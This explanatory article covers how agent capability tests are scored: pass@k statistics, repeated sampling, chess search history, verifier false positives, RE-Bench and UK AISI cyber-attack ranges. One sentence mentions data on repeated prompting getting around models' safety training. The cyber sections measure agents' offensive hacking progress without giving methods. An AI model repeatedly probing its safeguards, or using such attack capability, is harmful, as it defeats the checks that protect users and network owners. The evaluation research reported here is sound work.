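# Sloppy but persistent AI agents and how capability tests score them

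## How agents are scored, and what many attempts change

An AI agent is an AI model that works on a task over many steps, using tools such as a command line or a web browser and using the result of each action to choose the next. Companies use agents to write software, answer customers, do research and operate ordinary computer programs. Developers, buyers and governments test agents to learn what they can do. Each test consists of a set of tasks and a rule for scoring the agent's work. The rule matters a great deal for agents that make many mistakes but can easily try again for a long time.

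Suppose a website lets anyone log in with an empty password, and two agents are asked to fix it. The first opens the right file, changes a few lines, runs the tests and stops after ten steps. The second opens several wrong files, breaks the login page twice, undoes its own changes, and after three hundred steps submits a long, repetitive patch that also fixes the bug. A tester who reads the patches or counts the steps will prefer the first agent, but one who only checks whether an empty password still works will give both the same score. On a harder bug, the second agent could score higher, because the first might stop after one wrong attempt while the second keeps trying until something works. Testers therefore have to decide what to measure before they can say which agent is more capable.

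### The parts of a test

An attempt is one run of an agent at a task, from a fresh start to finish. Attempts at the same task differ because a language model's output varies from run to run. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for developers who build agent tests, distinguishes the transcript of an attempt (the full record of what the agent wrote and did) from its outcome (the state of the world when the attempt ended). A flight-booking agent may finish by writing that it has booked the flight, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the airline's database.

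The scaffold is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and a working loop, so a test of an agent always tests the model and the scaffold together. The evaluation organisation METR (2024) built four scaffolds for its experiments with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The simplest offered a command line and Python. In the most elaborate, the model proposed eight possible actions at every step, and a second model, which METR had trained on human ratings, picked one.

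Testers also set a token budget, which caps the number of tokens (pieces of words) an agent may read and write in one attempt. METR allowed 500,000 tokens per task, intending this to be at least ten times what an efficient solution needs, and its 2024 agents had stopped improving by that point. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), allowed between 5 and 30 million tokens in its main experiment. Caps keep tests affordable and comparable, but AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* points out that anyone who sets one is assuming a larger budget would not change the result much.

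The last part is the verifier, which distinguishes correct results from wrong ones. It can be a test suite, a proof checker or a human reviewer. It matters whether the agent can consult the verifier while it works. McFadyen and colleagues ran their main tasks both ways. In one condition, the agent could submit repeatedly but was told only that its answer had been saved. In the other, called oracle feedback, it learned after each submission whether the answer was correct (or, on one medical benchmark, how many points it had earned), and the attempt ended at the first fully correct answer.

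### Ways of scoring

The empty-password bug comes from Anthropic's guide, which sketches a grading plan for it that uses nearly every kind of score at once.

An outcome score depends on whether the agent reached the goal, not on how it got there. For the password bug, two automatic tests check that the login page now rejects an empty password and a missing one. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of real bug reports from Python projects, is scored the same way. A solution passes if it makes the failing tests succeed without breaking others.

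Scoring a patch for quality requires reading it. In Anthropic's plan, a language model grades the patch against a written rubric for code quality. A human expert could do the same but would cost more. The tidy agent scores higher on quality because its patch is short and a colleague could maintain it.

Efficiency scores count the steps, tokens, time or money an agent uses. Anthropic's example test of a customer-refund agent limits the conversation to ten turns, so an agent that sorts out the refund on the eleventh turn fails that part of the test. Cost per success combines efficiency and outcome by dividing the total cost of all attempts by the number that succeed.

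Per-step accuracy is the share of single steps in a task that an agent gets right. In the refund example, the agent must verify the customer's identity, process a refund of no more than $100, and send a confirmation. An agent that forgets the confirmation gets two of the three steps right. When per-step accuracy is low, errors compound over a long task, but how badly depends on whether the agent can notice and repair them.

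Any of these scores can also be wrong for reasons unrelated to tidiness. Anthropic's model Opus 4.5 failed a flight-booking task in the benchmark τ2-bench because it found a loophole in the airline's policy that gave the customer a better result than the test's designers had expected. AISI reads transcripts as well as counting passes, partly because a bug in the test environment can stop an agent that would otherwise have succeeded. According to Anthropic's guide, when a leading model fails a task on all of many attempts, the most likely explanation is that the task is broken.

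### Many attempts at one task

Suppose an agent solves a certain task with probability p each time it tries, and each attempt is independent of the others. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, so k attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance that at least one succeeds is what remains:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

An agent that succeeds in 5% of its attempts looks close to useless on a single try. Its chance of at least one success is 40% in 10 attempts, 64% in 20, and about 92% in 50, since the chance that all 50 fail is 0.95^50, or roughly 0.077.

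Pass^k instead measures the probability that all k attempts succeed, which is p^k. It falls as k grows, so an agent with a 75% success rate succeeds three times in a row only about 42% of the time. Pass@k suits tasks where one success is enough and failures do little harm, such as searching for a proof, while pass^k suits tasks like customer service, where each failure affects a different customer.

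Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, a paper from Microsoft, show how much the number of attempts can matter. They tested a model on about 500 business tasks before and after extra training by reinforcement learning. With one attempt per task, the trained version was clearly better. On the banking tasks, for instance, it succeeded 62% of the time, compared with 48% before the training. With five attempts per task, the difference between the versions was no longer statistically significant, and with twenty it had almost vanished. They interpret this to mean that training mostly made the model more dependable on tasks it could already solve. The same training would therefore correctly register as real progress on a test with one attempt per task and as almost none on a test with twenty.

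The formula assumes that attempts are independent, as *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) spells out. This holds for fresh starts from the same prompt, but not for an agent that retries inside one long attempt, because the agent can see its earlier failures and may learn from them or repeat itself. Testers have to measure the value of that kind of persistence because they can't calculate it from p.

The other is that nobody knows p. A tester runs N attempts, sees c successes, and may be tempted to put c/N into the formula. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), the paper that introduced OpenAI's code-writing model Codex, showed that this gives answers that are consistently too low. Its alternative takes all possible groups of k attempts out of the N and asks what share of them contains at least one success:

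estimated pass@k = 1 − C(N − c, k) / C(N, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. With one success in 20 attempts and k = 10, exactly half of the groups contain the success, so the estimate is 50%, whereas the shortcut gives 40%. If there are no successes at all the estimate is zero for every k, which does not prove that the task is out of reach. An agent with a true success rate of 5% fails 20 times in a row more than a third of the time.

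### Why the average rate is not enough

A second agent also averages 5%, but it always solves the same five tasks out of a hundred and never solves the others. Its score stays at 5% even with fifty attempts per task. A test with one attempt per task can't distinguish it from the agent that has a 5% chance at every task. Real agents fall somewhere between the two, so the table adds a third agent, whose success rates are spread evenly across the tasks from 0 to 10% and also average 5%.

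| Share of tasks solved at least once | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 50 attempts | 500 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% chance on every task | 5% | 40% | 92% | nearly 100% |
| Chances spread evenly from 0 to 10% | 5% | 38% | 80% | 98% |
| Certain on 5% of tasks, hopeless on the rest | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% |

This is why Milletarì and Kundu insist on computing pass@k for each task before averaging. Putting the average success rate into the formula instead gives too high a number when k is above 1 and the tasks differ in difficulty.

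The error can be large. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) gave small language models up to 10,000 attempts at each problem. Google's Gemma-2B solved an average of 0.02% of programming-contest problems per attempt. Applied to that average, the formula predicts that the model would solve 86% of the problems within 10,000 attempts. It solved 7.1%, which is still more than 300 times its single-attempt rate.

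Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, found that the failure rate on each individual problem does fall exponentially, as the formula requires. But a small fraction of problems with tiny success rates can make the average improve only as a power law, which is far slower. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) describes the difference in terms of how many more attempts an improvement takes. Each time the agent in the table's top row halves its remaining failures, it needs about 14 more attempts, while the agent in the middle row needs roughly as many more as it has already made. Problems with a success rate of exactly zero stay unsolved at any number of attempts. This may be the case for the Pythia models, an older open family that Brown and colleagues also tested on the programming contests. None of the eight sizes solved any problem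 in 10,000 attempts per problem.

Telling these agents apart takes repeated attempts at each task, and the result still depends on the cut-off for counting a task as solved. McFadyen and colleagues split the progress between model generations into reach (which tasks a model can solve), reliability (how often it solves those) and efficiency (how many tokens it needs). They count a task as within reach if the model solves it in at least two of five attempts, to rule out single lucky successes. That is sensible for their purpose, but the agent with a 5% chance at everything would meet this threshold on only about 2% of tasks, fewer than the agent that can do only five tasks.

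### Recognising a success

This all assumes that someone can pick the one good result out of fifty. Brown and colleagues therefore separate coverage, the share of problems for which at least one attempt is correct, from the ability to identify the correct attempt. When a test suite does the checking, a problem counts as solved if any attempt passes. On SWE-bench Lite, a collection of real software bugs, the open model DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9% of the problems with one attempt and 56% with 250.

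Extra attempts helped much less on mathematics problems without an automatic checker. Going from 100 to 10,000 attempts raised the coverage of the small model Llama-3-8B-Instruct, meaning the share of problems with at least one correct attempt, from 82.9% to 98.44%. But the methods for choosing one final answer, by majority vote or with a second model that scores answers, usually failed to pick a correct one, and their largest improvement over the same range was from 40.50% to 41.41%.

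A milder form of the problem appears within single attempts. McFadyen and colleagues gave credit in their no-feedback condition if any of the agent's submissions was correct. When they counted only the first submission, or only the last, which they consider arguably closer to real use, success rates fell on most of the benchmarks.

### Sloppy, tireless and effective

An agent is sloppy if it makes many mistakes along the way, wastes steps or leaves an ugly result. It is tireless if it can keep making useful new tries for as long as its budget lasts. Many agents are not tireless, because they run out of ideas before they use up their tokens. In the AISI study, 31% of the attempts with oracle feedback on SWE-Bench Pro, a harder set of software tasks, ended because the agent kept submitting essentially the same wrong answer. Only 0.3% ended because the agent had used up its budget.

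A test's result also depends on how hard the testers tried to draw out the model's abilities. The elicitation gap is the difference between a model's performance in a given test set-up and its performance in a better one. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) cites earlier work in which Claude Sonnet 3.5 scored 33% on SWE-bench Verified with little elicitation effort and 62.2% with a lot. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of published AI evaluations, concludes that a statement about a model's abilities that leaves out the set-up is "really just a claim about a testing configuration".

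Effective capability is what an agent can achieve in a stated setting, given its budget, its number of attempts, the available verifier and the consequences of failure. If an agent has a 5% chance of success per attempt, its effective capability on a task is about 92% when it gets fifty tries and a reliable test suite picks out the success, but 5% when it gets only one. If the first failure sets off an alarm or deletes a customer's data, even 5% overstates its effective capability.

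A test can misjudge a sloppy but persistent agent in three ways. If it scores elegance, efficiency or the correctness of individual steps, it may rate the agent as weak even though the agent would reach the goal in practice. If it scores only the final outcome, it may rate the agent as useful even though somebody still has to find the good result, clean it up or deal with the consequences of the failures. And if the budget runs out while the agent is still making progress, a low score on either measure may reflect the budget more than the agent's ability.

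## Brute-force search in chess, Go and language models

Chess programmers argued for decades about machines that work like a sloppy but persistent agent. A chess program may look at millions of positions before each move, most of them reached through moves no good player would consider. Anyone who judged the program by the average quality of those moves would think it hopeless. But it plays only one move, and trying out the others takes only computing time.

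### Shannon's two strategies

In *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950), Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, described two ways for a machine to choose a move. Calculating every game to its end was impractical. A typical position offers about 30 legal moves, so one move by each side gives roughly 1,000 possibilities, and a 40-move game gives about 10^120. A program therefore has to stop early and estimate who is ahead. Shannon made a rough estimate by adding up the values of the pieces (nine points for a queen, five for a rook and so on), with small corrections for features such as weak pawns.

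Claude Shannon's type A strategy examines every possible sequence of moves to a fixed depth. Type B examines only the promising sequences and follows each until the position is stable enough to evaluate.

Shannon expected a type A machine to be slow and weak. Looking three moves ahead for each side would mean evaluating about a billion positions, which would take more than 16 minutes per move even at one microsecond per position. The machine would also stop calculating in the middle of exchanges and count a queen as won when the opponent was about to recapture. Human masters were far more selective. In an experiment by the psychologist Adriaan de Groot, one master chose a move after considering 44 positions.

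Shannon thought even type B relied too much on "brute force". He compared it to a beginner with "tremendous energy and accuracy for calculation" but no experience. But he also listed "freedom from laziness" among the machine's advantages over people, and thought a good program should calculate more than a human does because computers are good at it.

Programmers mostly preferred type B until the 1970s, according to the Chessprogramming wiki's *Claude Shannon* page. Then computers became faster and the methods for searching everything improved. The most important of these methods was alpha-beta pruning, which Shannon had not considered. It lets a program skip the remaining replies to a move once it has found one that refutes the move.

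Marsland (1991), in *Computer Chess and Search*, gives the size of the saving in the best case, where the program always happens to try the strongest move first. With W possible moves at every turn, a full search to depth D has to evaluate W^D final positions. The pruned search needs only

W^⌈D/2⌉ + W^⌊D/2⌋ − 1

where the brackets mean rounding D/2 up and down. For 35 moves per turn and a depth of six, this is about 86,000 positions instead of 1.8 billion, and the program arrives at the same evaluation. "Brute force" is therefore a slightly misleading name. The winning programs skipped most of the work too, but only where they could prove that it made no difference, whereas a type B program could throw away the best move because it looked bad at first sight. The program Blitz, for instance, started out as selective. Its programmers switched to a full search when they got a faster computer,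 and Marsland notes that the time saved by discarding moves had often not been worth the risk.

### Belle and the value of depth

Ken Thompson and Joe Condon of Bell Labs built Belle, a type A program with special-purpose hardware. By 1980 it examined about 160,000 positions per second. In that year's world computer championship it tied for first place with Chaos, one of the few remaining selective programs, and then won the playoff convincingly. Marsland considered this perhaps the best evidence so far that deeper search more than makes up for a lack of chess knowledge.

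Thompson also measured how much searching deeper improved Belle's play by matching it against copies of itself that differed only in how many plies (single moves by one side) they searched. *A New Self-Play Experiment in Computer Chess* (Heinz, 2000) lists the results. In the first experiment, published in 1982, versions searching between three and eight plies gained an average of 246 rating points for each additional ply. In the second, which went up to nine plies, the gain was 217 points. On the usual chess scale, a player with a 200-point lead should score about 76%, so each extra ply made Belle clearly stronger.

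Each ply also takes several times as much computation as the one before. If the number of positions grows by a factor of about 5.5 per ply, then 250 points per ply is roughly 100 points per doubling of computing power. Thompson's results are an early curve of capability against compute, from which he estimated that a program searching 12 or 13 plies could compete for the world title. The language-model experiments below also show that steady gains require multiplying the effort repeatedly.

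The evidence for the curve was weak because each of Thompson's matches had only 20 games. In one of them, the five-ply version scored 14.5 points out of 20 against the four-ply version. The formula Heinz uses gives a 95% confidence interval of 53% to 92% for its expected score, which corresponds to a lead of 20 to more than 400 rating points.

Heinz concluded that at least 1,000 games per match were needed to find out whether the returns to search depth diminish. He ran 17,150 games between two versions of the commercial program Fritz 6, one searching a ply deeper than the other, at depths of 5 to 12 plies. The returns did diminish. As both versions searched more deeply, the one with the extra ply won less often and drew more often, but didn't lose more often.

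### What the experts had predicted

Marsland records the predictions of a 1984 panel of computer-chess experts on when a computer would become the undisputed best player. Monty Newborn, who had organised the first computer tournaments, thought it would take five years. Tony Scherzer and Bob Hyatt, who each worked on a leading program, guessed around the end of the century. Thompson thought it was inevitable. Marsland was the most pessimistic, answering "never, or not until the limits on human skill are known".

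Strong players had been sceptical for longer. In 1968 David Levy, an International Master, bet $1,000 that no computer would beat him within ten years. The lecture slides *Chess and Informatics* record that he won the bet in 1978, beating the program Chess 4.7 by 4.5 to 1.5. But he lost one game, the first that a computer had won against a master.

Artificial-intelligence researchers were disappointed for a different reason. Many had hoped that a program would have to reason somewhat like a person to play well. According to Marsland, almost every method that reputable AI experts had proposed for chess failed, while simple ideas, hard work and faster machines succeeded, and the field only reluctantly accepted brute force as part of intelligent systems. Thompson wrote in his foreword to *ComputerChess History* (1990) that chess was "steadily yielding to the onslaught of technology". He mentioned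 the hope that Go would become what chess had failed to be, a "Drosophila" of AI, after the fruit fly from which biologists learned so much about genetics. A program that won by calculation was a poor result for researchers who wanted to learn how intelligence works, but players still had reason to worry that it would beat them.

IBM's Deep Blue lost to the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1996 and beat him by 3.5 to 2.5 in May 1997. Scherzer and Hyatt had come closest to predicting the date. Deep Blue examined between 100 and 200 million positions per second and typically searched about twelve plies, close to the depth Thompson had named, before following some lines further. It looked more deeply at forcing moves and relied on an elaborate evaluation that its designers had tuned with help from grandmasters, so it was not purely type A. Still, it chose which moves to examine crudely compared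 with Kasparov.

### Go and AlphaZero

The same approach failed at Go for decades. A typical Go position has about 250 legal moves, so looking three plies ahead means considering more than 15 million positions, compared with about 43,000 in chess. Programmers also had no quick way to estimate who was ahead. Counting pieces works tolerably well in chess, but in Go all stones are alike, and whether a group is worth anything may depend on fights much later in the game. Searching further produced more positions that the program could not evaluate. The best programs of the early 2010s estimated positions by playing thousands of partly random games to the end, and they reached the level of strong amateurs.

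Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, four games to one in 2016. It used neural networks to suggest moves and judge positions. In an earlier match against another professional, it examined thousands of times fewer positions than Deep Blue did against Kasparov.

Its successor AlphaZero brought the method back to chess. DeepMind matched it against Stockfish, one of the strongest conventional chess programs, in 1,000 games. AlphaZero won 155, lost 6 and drew the rest while examining about 60,000 positions per second to Stockfish's 60 million. It had learned by playing tens of millions of games against itself, so much of the computing had moved from the match to the training.

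A score based on search efficiency would have correctly put AlphaZero ahead of Stockfish, but wrongly put Kasparov ahead of Deep Blue. The outcome in each case depended on how much a player gained from each position it examined, multiplied by the number of positions it could examine. Extra search helped most when the program could tell good positions from bad ones fairly reliably and with little computation.

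### Repeated sampling from language models

The crudest way to search with a language model is to give it the same problem many times. Brown and colleagues tested this in 2024, keeping every attempt independent. They used five sets of problems: school mathematics, harder competition mathematics, formal proofs, programming contests and the real software bugs of SWE-bench Lite. Each attempt at a software bug was a complete run in which the model used tools to find and edit the right file. To save money, they stopped at 250 attempts per bug.

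The open model rose from 15.9% to 56% on those bugs, passing the best single-attempt system of the time, which used GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet together and solved 43%. With enough attempts, models weaker than GPT-4o beat its single-attempt score on all five sets. A few attempts by a weaker model were also much cheaper than one attempt by a stronger model. The table uses Brown and colleagues' figures for the 300 bugs, with the same scaffold throughout, and adds the cost per success.

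| Model | Attempts per bug | Bugs solved | Total cost | Cost per solved bug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct | 5 | 29.6% | $10.80 | $0.12 |
| GPT-4o | 1 | 24.0% | $39 | $0.54 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1 | 26.7% | $51 | $0.64 |

With the same amount of computing, the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 solved more mathematics problems than the 70-billion-parameter version, but the larger model nearly always did better in programming contests.

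Coverage grew smoothly with the number of attempts over several orders of magnitude. Brown and colleagues found that a simple curve often fitted it well:

coverage ≈ exp(a·k^b)

Here k is the number of attempts, and a and b are negative constants that depend on the model and the task. When coverage is plotted against the number of attempts on a logarithmic scale, models of the same family have curves of similar shape, shifted sideways. Raising coverage from 20% to 40% therefore takes about the same multiple of attempts for a weak model as for a strong one, although the weak model needs many more attempts to reach 20%. Pythia-160M, a tiny model by current standards, went from 0.27% on the competition mathematics with one attempt to 57% with 10,000.

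That last figure is less impressive than it looks, because the mathematics problems were scored only on the final answer, and a model that guesses 10,000 times will sometimes guess correctly. Brown and colleagues checked 105 correct answers by hand and found sound reasoning in more than 90%, but those answers came from a much stronger model working on school mathematics. *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) compared automatic scores with human checking and found a gap that did not close with more samples. The gap was wider on harder problems, the ones extra attempts are supposed to solve.

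The software result has a different weakness, which is that the same tests both picked out the successful patch and graded it. A developer with a newly reported bug usually has no such test, so 56% is what the model could achieve if somebody reliably recognised its successes. For 11.3% of the bugs, the tests could also give different results when run twice on the same patch, although leaving those bugs out made little difference to the overall findings. In the programming contests, the tests rejected some solutions known to be correct, on 35 of the 122 problems that Brown and colleagues could check.

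Where there was no automatic verifier, the gains mostly stopped after about 100 attempts. Majority voting shows one reason why. It submits the most common answer, so a right answer that the model finds only once in 1,000 attempts will not win.

Methods for choosing an answer have since improved. In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, Iyengar (2026) analysed Llama 3.1 70B's answers to 500 competition mathematics problems. Choosing the answer with the best combined score from many automatic graders gave a correct result 86 to 93% of the time, depending on the number of attempts. The figure was about 81% when language models only accepted or rejected answers. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the same combined score did worse than asking a single language-model judge once.

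### Why the average improves so slowly

Extra attempts help less when tasks differ in difficulty, as explained in the first section. Schaeffer and colleagues worked out exactly when the remaining failures follow a power law, meaning that they are proportional to a negative power of the number of attempts.

After k attempts at every problem in a test, an agent has probably solved those where its success rate is well above 1/k, but probably not those where the rate is well below 1/k. The share of problems still unsolved is roughly the share with success rates below 1/k. If the share with rates below 1/k is proportional to (1/k)^b, the unsolved share falls as k^−b, which is a power law. Schaeffer and colleagues proved that this kind of distribution of success rates near zero is sufficient for the power law and, under mild assumptions, necessary.

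The exponent b determines how many more attempts it takes to reduce failures. With b = 1, which corresponds to success rates spread evenly near zero, ten times as many attempts cut failures to about a tenth. With b = 0.5, many more problems have tiny success rates, and the same reduction takes a hundred times as many attempts. In both cases, nearly all the failures that remain after many attempts come from the few hardest problems.

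Schaeffer and colleagues also examined data on how often repeated prompting got around models' safety training, and one exception in that data supports the explanation. The small model Llama 3 8B had no group of very resistant prompts, and the average success rate of repeated prompting against it rose faster than any power law.

They suggested that benchmarks often have the necessary shape because their designers deliberately include problems of widely varying difficulty. If so, how much an agent gains from persistence depends partly on the test. The same agent could show slow gains on a benchmark with a few nearly impossible problems and quick gains on a company's ordinary bugs.

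They also showed that testers can forecast the curve from fewer attempts by first estimating the distribution of success rates. In simulations, this matched the accuracy of the usual method with 100 to 10,000 times less computing. Problems that the agent never solved during the test make forecasting difficult, because some may have a success rate of one in a million and others zero. Testers have to assume how those rates are distributed.

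Trying a second model has limited benefit because models tend to fail on the same problems. In Iyengar's study of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-7B, the models' success rates on individual mathematics problems had a correlation of 0.80. Splitting the attempts between them added 1.6 percentage points, compared with the 5 it would have added if their failures had been independent. Agents show the same pattern on SWE-bench Verified, where all 175 systems with submitted results failed to fix the same 26 of the 500 software bugs.

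### When the verifier makes mistakes

Extra attempts can be harmful, not just wasteful, when the verifier sometimes accepts wrong solutions. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) showed in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* that these false positives limit what repeated attempts can achieve, however large the budget.

Suppose the agent with a 5% chance of success per attempt submits the first solution that passes a test suite, and the tests accept every correct solution but also 5% of the wrong ones. In 100 attempts, about five correct solutions and nearly five wrong ones would pass, so a passing solution is correct only about 51% of the time. More attempts raise the chance that some solution passes, but not the chance that a passing solution is correct. With perfect tests, the agent would succeed 92% of the time if it had fifty attempts, but with these tests no number of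 attempts would raise its success rate above about 51%.

Iyengar gives the general formula. If p is the chance that an attempt is correct, t the chance that the verifier accepts a correct solution, and f the chance that it accepts a wrong one, then the ceiling for a given task is

t·p / (t·p + f·(1 − p))

An agent with p = 50% would reach 95% with the same test suite. So tests that are good enough for a reliable agent can be inadequate for a sloppy one, which produces many more wrong solutions for them to catch.

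Stroebl and colleagues tested repeated sampling on two sets of small Python exercises, HumanEval and MBPP. They had models write many solutions to each exercise (at least 200 for HumanEval), kept those that passed the original tests, and checked these with a much larger set of hidden tests. Among these, solutions from weaker models failed the hidden tests more often. Some weak models could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited tries.

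Iyengar's analysis of the same exercises found that wrong solutions from stronger models were more likely to pass the original tests, with rates ranging from 1.5% for the old model Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o. This and the previous finding can both be true, because a weak model's mistakes are easier to catch but there are far more of them. A tester who has measured a test suite's error rate with one model therefore can't assume that it will be the same with another.

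Stroebl and colleagues then asked how many attempts are worth making if a wrong solution does damage. A correct solution earned one point, a false positive lost a fixed number of points, and computing carried no penalty. When a false positive lost four points, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models in their main comparison. With a large enough penalty, it was zero. The agent solves the easy exercises within a few attempts and then works only on the hard ones, where a solution that passes is more likely to be wrong. This effect was strong for Llama 3.1 70B and much weaker for the Code Llama models, and the researchers could not explain the difference.

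They also read ten of the false positives. One program was supposed to return the positive numbers in a list but turned decimals into whole numbers. The basic tests missed this because they contained only whole numbers. Others failed on an empty list or were too slow for large inputs. Across the whole set, false positives also followed the requested naming, commenting and length rules less well than correct solutions did, so a style score helped predict whether a program that passed the basic tests was correct.

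These were small exercises with human-written tests, so the numbers may not carry over to large software projects. The ceiling applies wherever a verifier accepts wrong results. It mostly doesn't affect proof checkers, which accept only valid proofs. It does affect language-model judges, and adding more judge calls may not help. Iyengar found that a third of the wrong answers to the competition mathematics problems were each accepted by at least six of eight judges. Taking a majority vote of nine judge calls rather than one made almost no difference on those problems, but it added as much as 4.8 percentage points on GPQA, where the judges' mistakes overlapped less.

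### Agents and human experts in RE-Bench

METR's *RE-Bench* (2024), by Wijk, Lin and colleagues, compared persistent agents with human experts on seven open-ended problems in machine-learning research engineering, such as making a piece of graphics-processor code run faster. Each problem has a continuous score, so participants can keep improving their solutions. METR collected 71 eight-hour attempts by 61 experts and tested agents based on leading models of the time, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-preview.

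The ranking depended on the time available. With a total of two hours per task, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. The experts were narrowly ahead with eight hours, and scored twice as high as the best agent with 32 hours. The agents could produce and test solutions more than ten times as fast as people, which gave them a large advantage early on. But they were worse at building on what they had learned, and the experts gained more from each additional hour.

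METR could divide each time budget into separate attempts and keep the best result. The 32 hours of human work were four eight-hour attempts by different people. The agents did best with many attempts of between half an hour and two hours. In a single long attempt, an agent could spend hours on an approach that was not working, while a fresh start gave it another chance to choose a good one. Eight hours is enough for sixteen half-hour attempts, and the best one was easy to find because most of the tasks let participants measure their score as they worked.

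A two-hour test would therefore have made these agents look far better than human experts, and a single eight-hour attempt would have understated what they could do in eight hours. Neither test gives a ranking that holds for every use. A company that needs a quick improvement and can measure it automatically would have got more from the agents, while one with a difficult problem and several days to work on it would have got more from the experts.

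The experts' lead no longer holds. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* reported in November 2026 that models usually match or beat the skilled people METR has tested on coding and optimisation tasks. Newer models also tend to gain less from parallel attempts, so the advantage of splitting up an agent's time may have shrunk.

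## Cyber tests by the UK AI Security Institute

The repeated-sampling experiments gave models many fresh starts at fairly short problems. In the cyber tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), an agent makes most of its mistakes inside one long attempt, where it can see what failed and try something else. AISI is part of the British government's science and technology department and has measured how well models can break into computer systems since 2023, so that the government and companies can prepare. Its scores depend on how far the agent gets. A wasted command uses some of the agent's tokens, and in most of the tests setting off an alarm carries no penalty.

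### Capture-the-flag tasks and cyber ranges

In a capture-the-flag task, the agent must find and exploit a weakness in a target system to get a hidden piece of text, the flag. Testers can check success very reliably, since an agent that submits the right text has almost certainly broken in. AISI has 96 of these narrow tasks at four levels of difficulty. The easiest are for people like data analysts, who have technical skills but know little about security, and the hardest usually require ten or more years of security experience. A model normally gets five attempts at each task, and its score is the share of attempts that succeed.

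These tasks are now almost too easy for the best models. No model could complete an expert-level task before April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in 73% of its attempts at expert-level tasks, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. Each task also tests a single skill, whereas a real attack can involve dozens of steps on many machines. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) gives other reasons why the institute began to build its own, larger tests, including that the tasks lack realism and represent defensive monitoring poorly.

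Those larger tests are cyber ranges, simulated computer networks in which an agent has to carry out a whole attack. The range AISI has used most in its published comparisons, The Last Ones, imitates a company network of about 20 machines. AISI divides the attack into 32 steps, ending with control of the whole network, and estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. A second range, Cooling Tower, simulates a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. In both ranges, the agent starts with access to the network.

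AISI reports the average number of steps a model completes and how many of its attempts reach the end. The step count measures progress rather than per-step accuracy, so an agent that fails fifty times at step 12 before succeeding scores the same as one that succeeds on its first try, provided it has tokens left. But an agent that never gets past step 12 earns no credit for later steps it could have completed. On Cooling Tower, for example, Mythos Preview got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, so its failure is weak evidence about whether it could attack industrial equipment.

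Counting steps does have an advantage over counting completed attacks. Until April 2026 no model had finished The Last Ones, so all of them would have scored zero on completion alone, while the step count showed that they were getting closer.

### What larger budgets add

AISI worked with Irregular, a company that tests leading models against security challenges, to find out how much capability tests miss under the usual budget caps. Each tested models released before and during November 2025 on part of its own private set of tasks. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns, in each of which the model acts and sees the result. AISI's attempts could produce more text than a model can take in at once, so it gave its agents a tool that condensed the earlier history. Recent models could make good use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than testers typically allowed.

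Success rates at AISI rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of tokens:

success rate ≈ a + b·log₂(tokens)

Here b is the number of percentage points the agent gains each time the budget doubles. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. The budget doubles about 4.6 times between those two points, so each doubling adds a little over 5 percentage points. The next 5 points would take another 50 million tokens, as many as the agent needed to reach 30%.

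Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget was raised from 10 million to 50 million tokens. A tester who stopped at 10 million would have recorded these tasks as beyond the models' abilities. Even at the 50-million limit, an average attempt cost only around $10, and the most expensive cost less than $60. Irregular's average costs ranged from under $1 for easier challenges to about $20 for most hard ones, with a few approaching $100. Testing becomes expensive because a reliable estimate requires many tasks and several attempts at each.

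Newer models gained more from the larger token budgets than older ones did. The older models often stopped improving early because they lost track of what they had done, recovered badly from failures and planned poorly over long stretches, so giving them more tokens mostly raised the cost. An agent therefore needs some skill before it can benefit from persistence.

AISI cautions that these findings concern only cyber tasks, and that METR's results suggest the gains at high budgets may not extend to all software engineering. AISI and Irregular could not precisely separate the model's contribution from the scaffold's, although comparisons with the same type of scaffold suggested that the model mattered. They had enough attempts to show that success rises with the budget, but too few to estimate the true success rates precisely, so the curves could shift with more data.

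A larger token budget can also be split among separate attempts. If the model with a 5% success rate at 2 million tokens made 25 such attempts at each task, using 50 million tokens per task, it would solve 72% of the tasks, compared with the 30% it might solve with one long attempt at each. The 72% figure holds only if the model has the same chance of success on every task.

AISI still uses a low cap, but only to track progress over time. It estimates the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model completes 80% of the time. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* puts this at 16 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, with a cap of 2.5 million tokens per task. In February 2026 AISI estimated that this length was doubling every 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then did considerably better than that trend. Without the cap, these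 models succeed so often that the calculation no longer works. The cap understates what they can do, but AISI accepts this because the cap keeps the models comparable.

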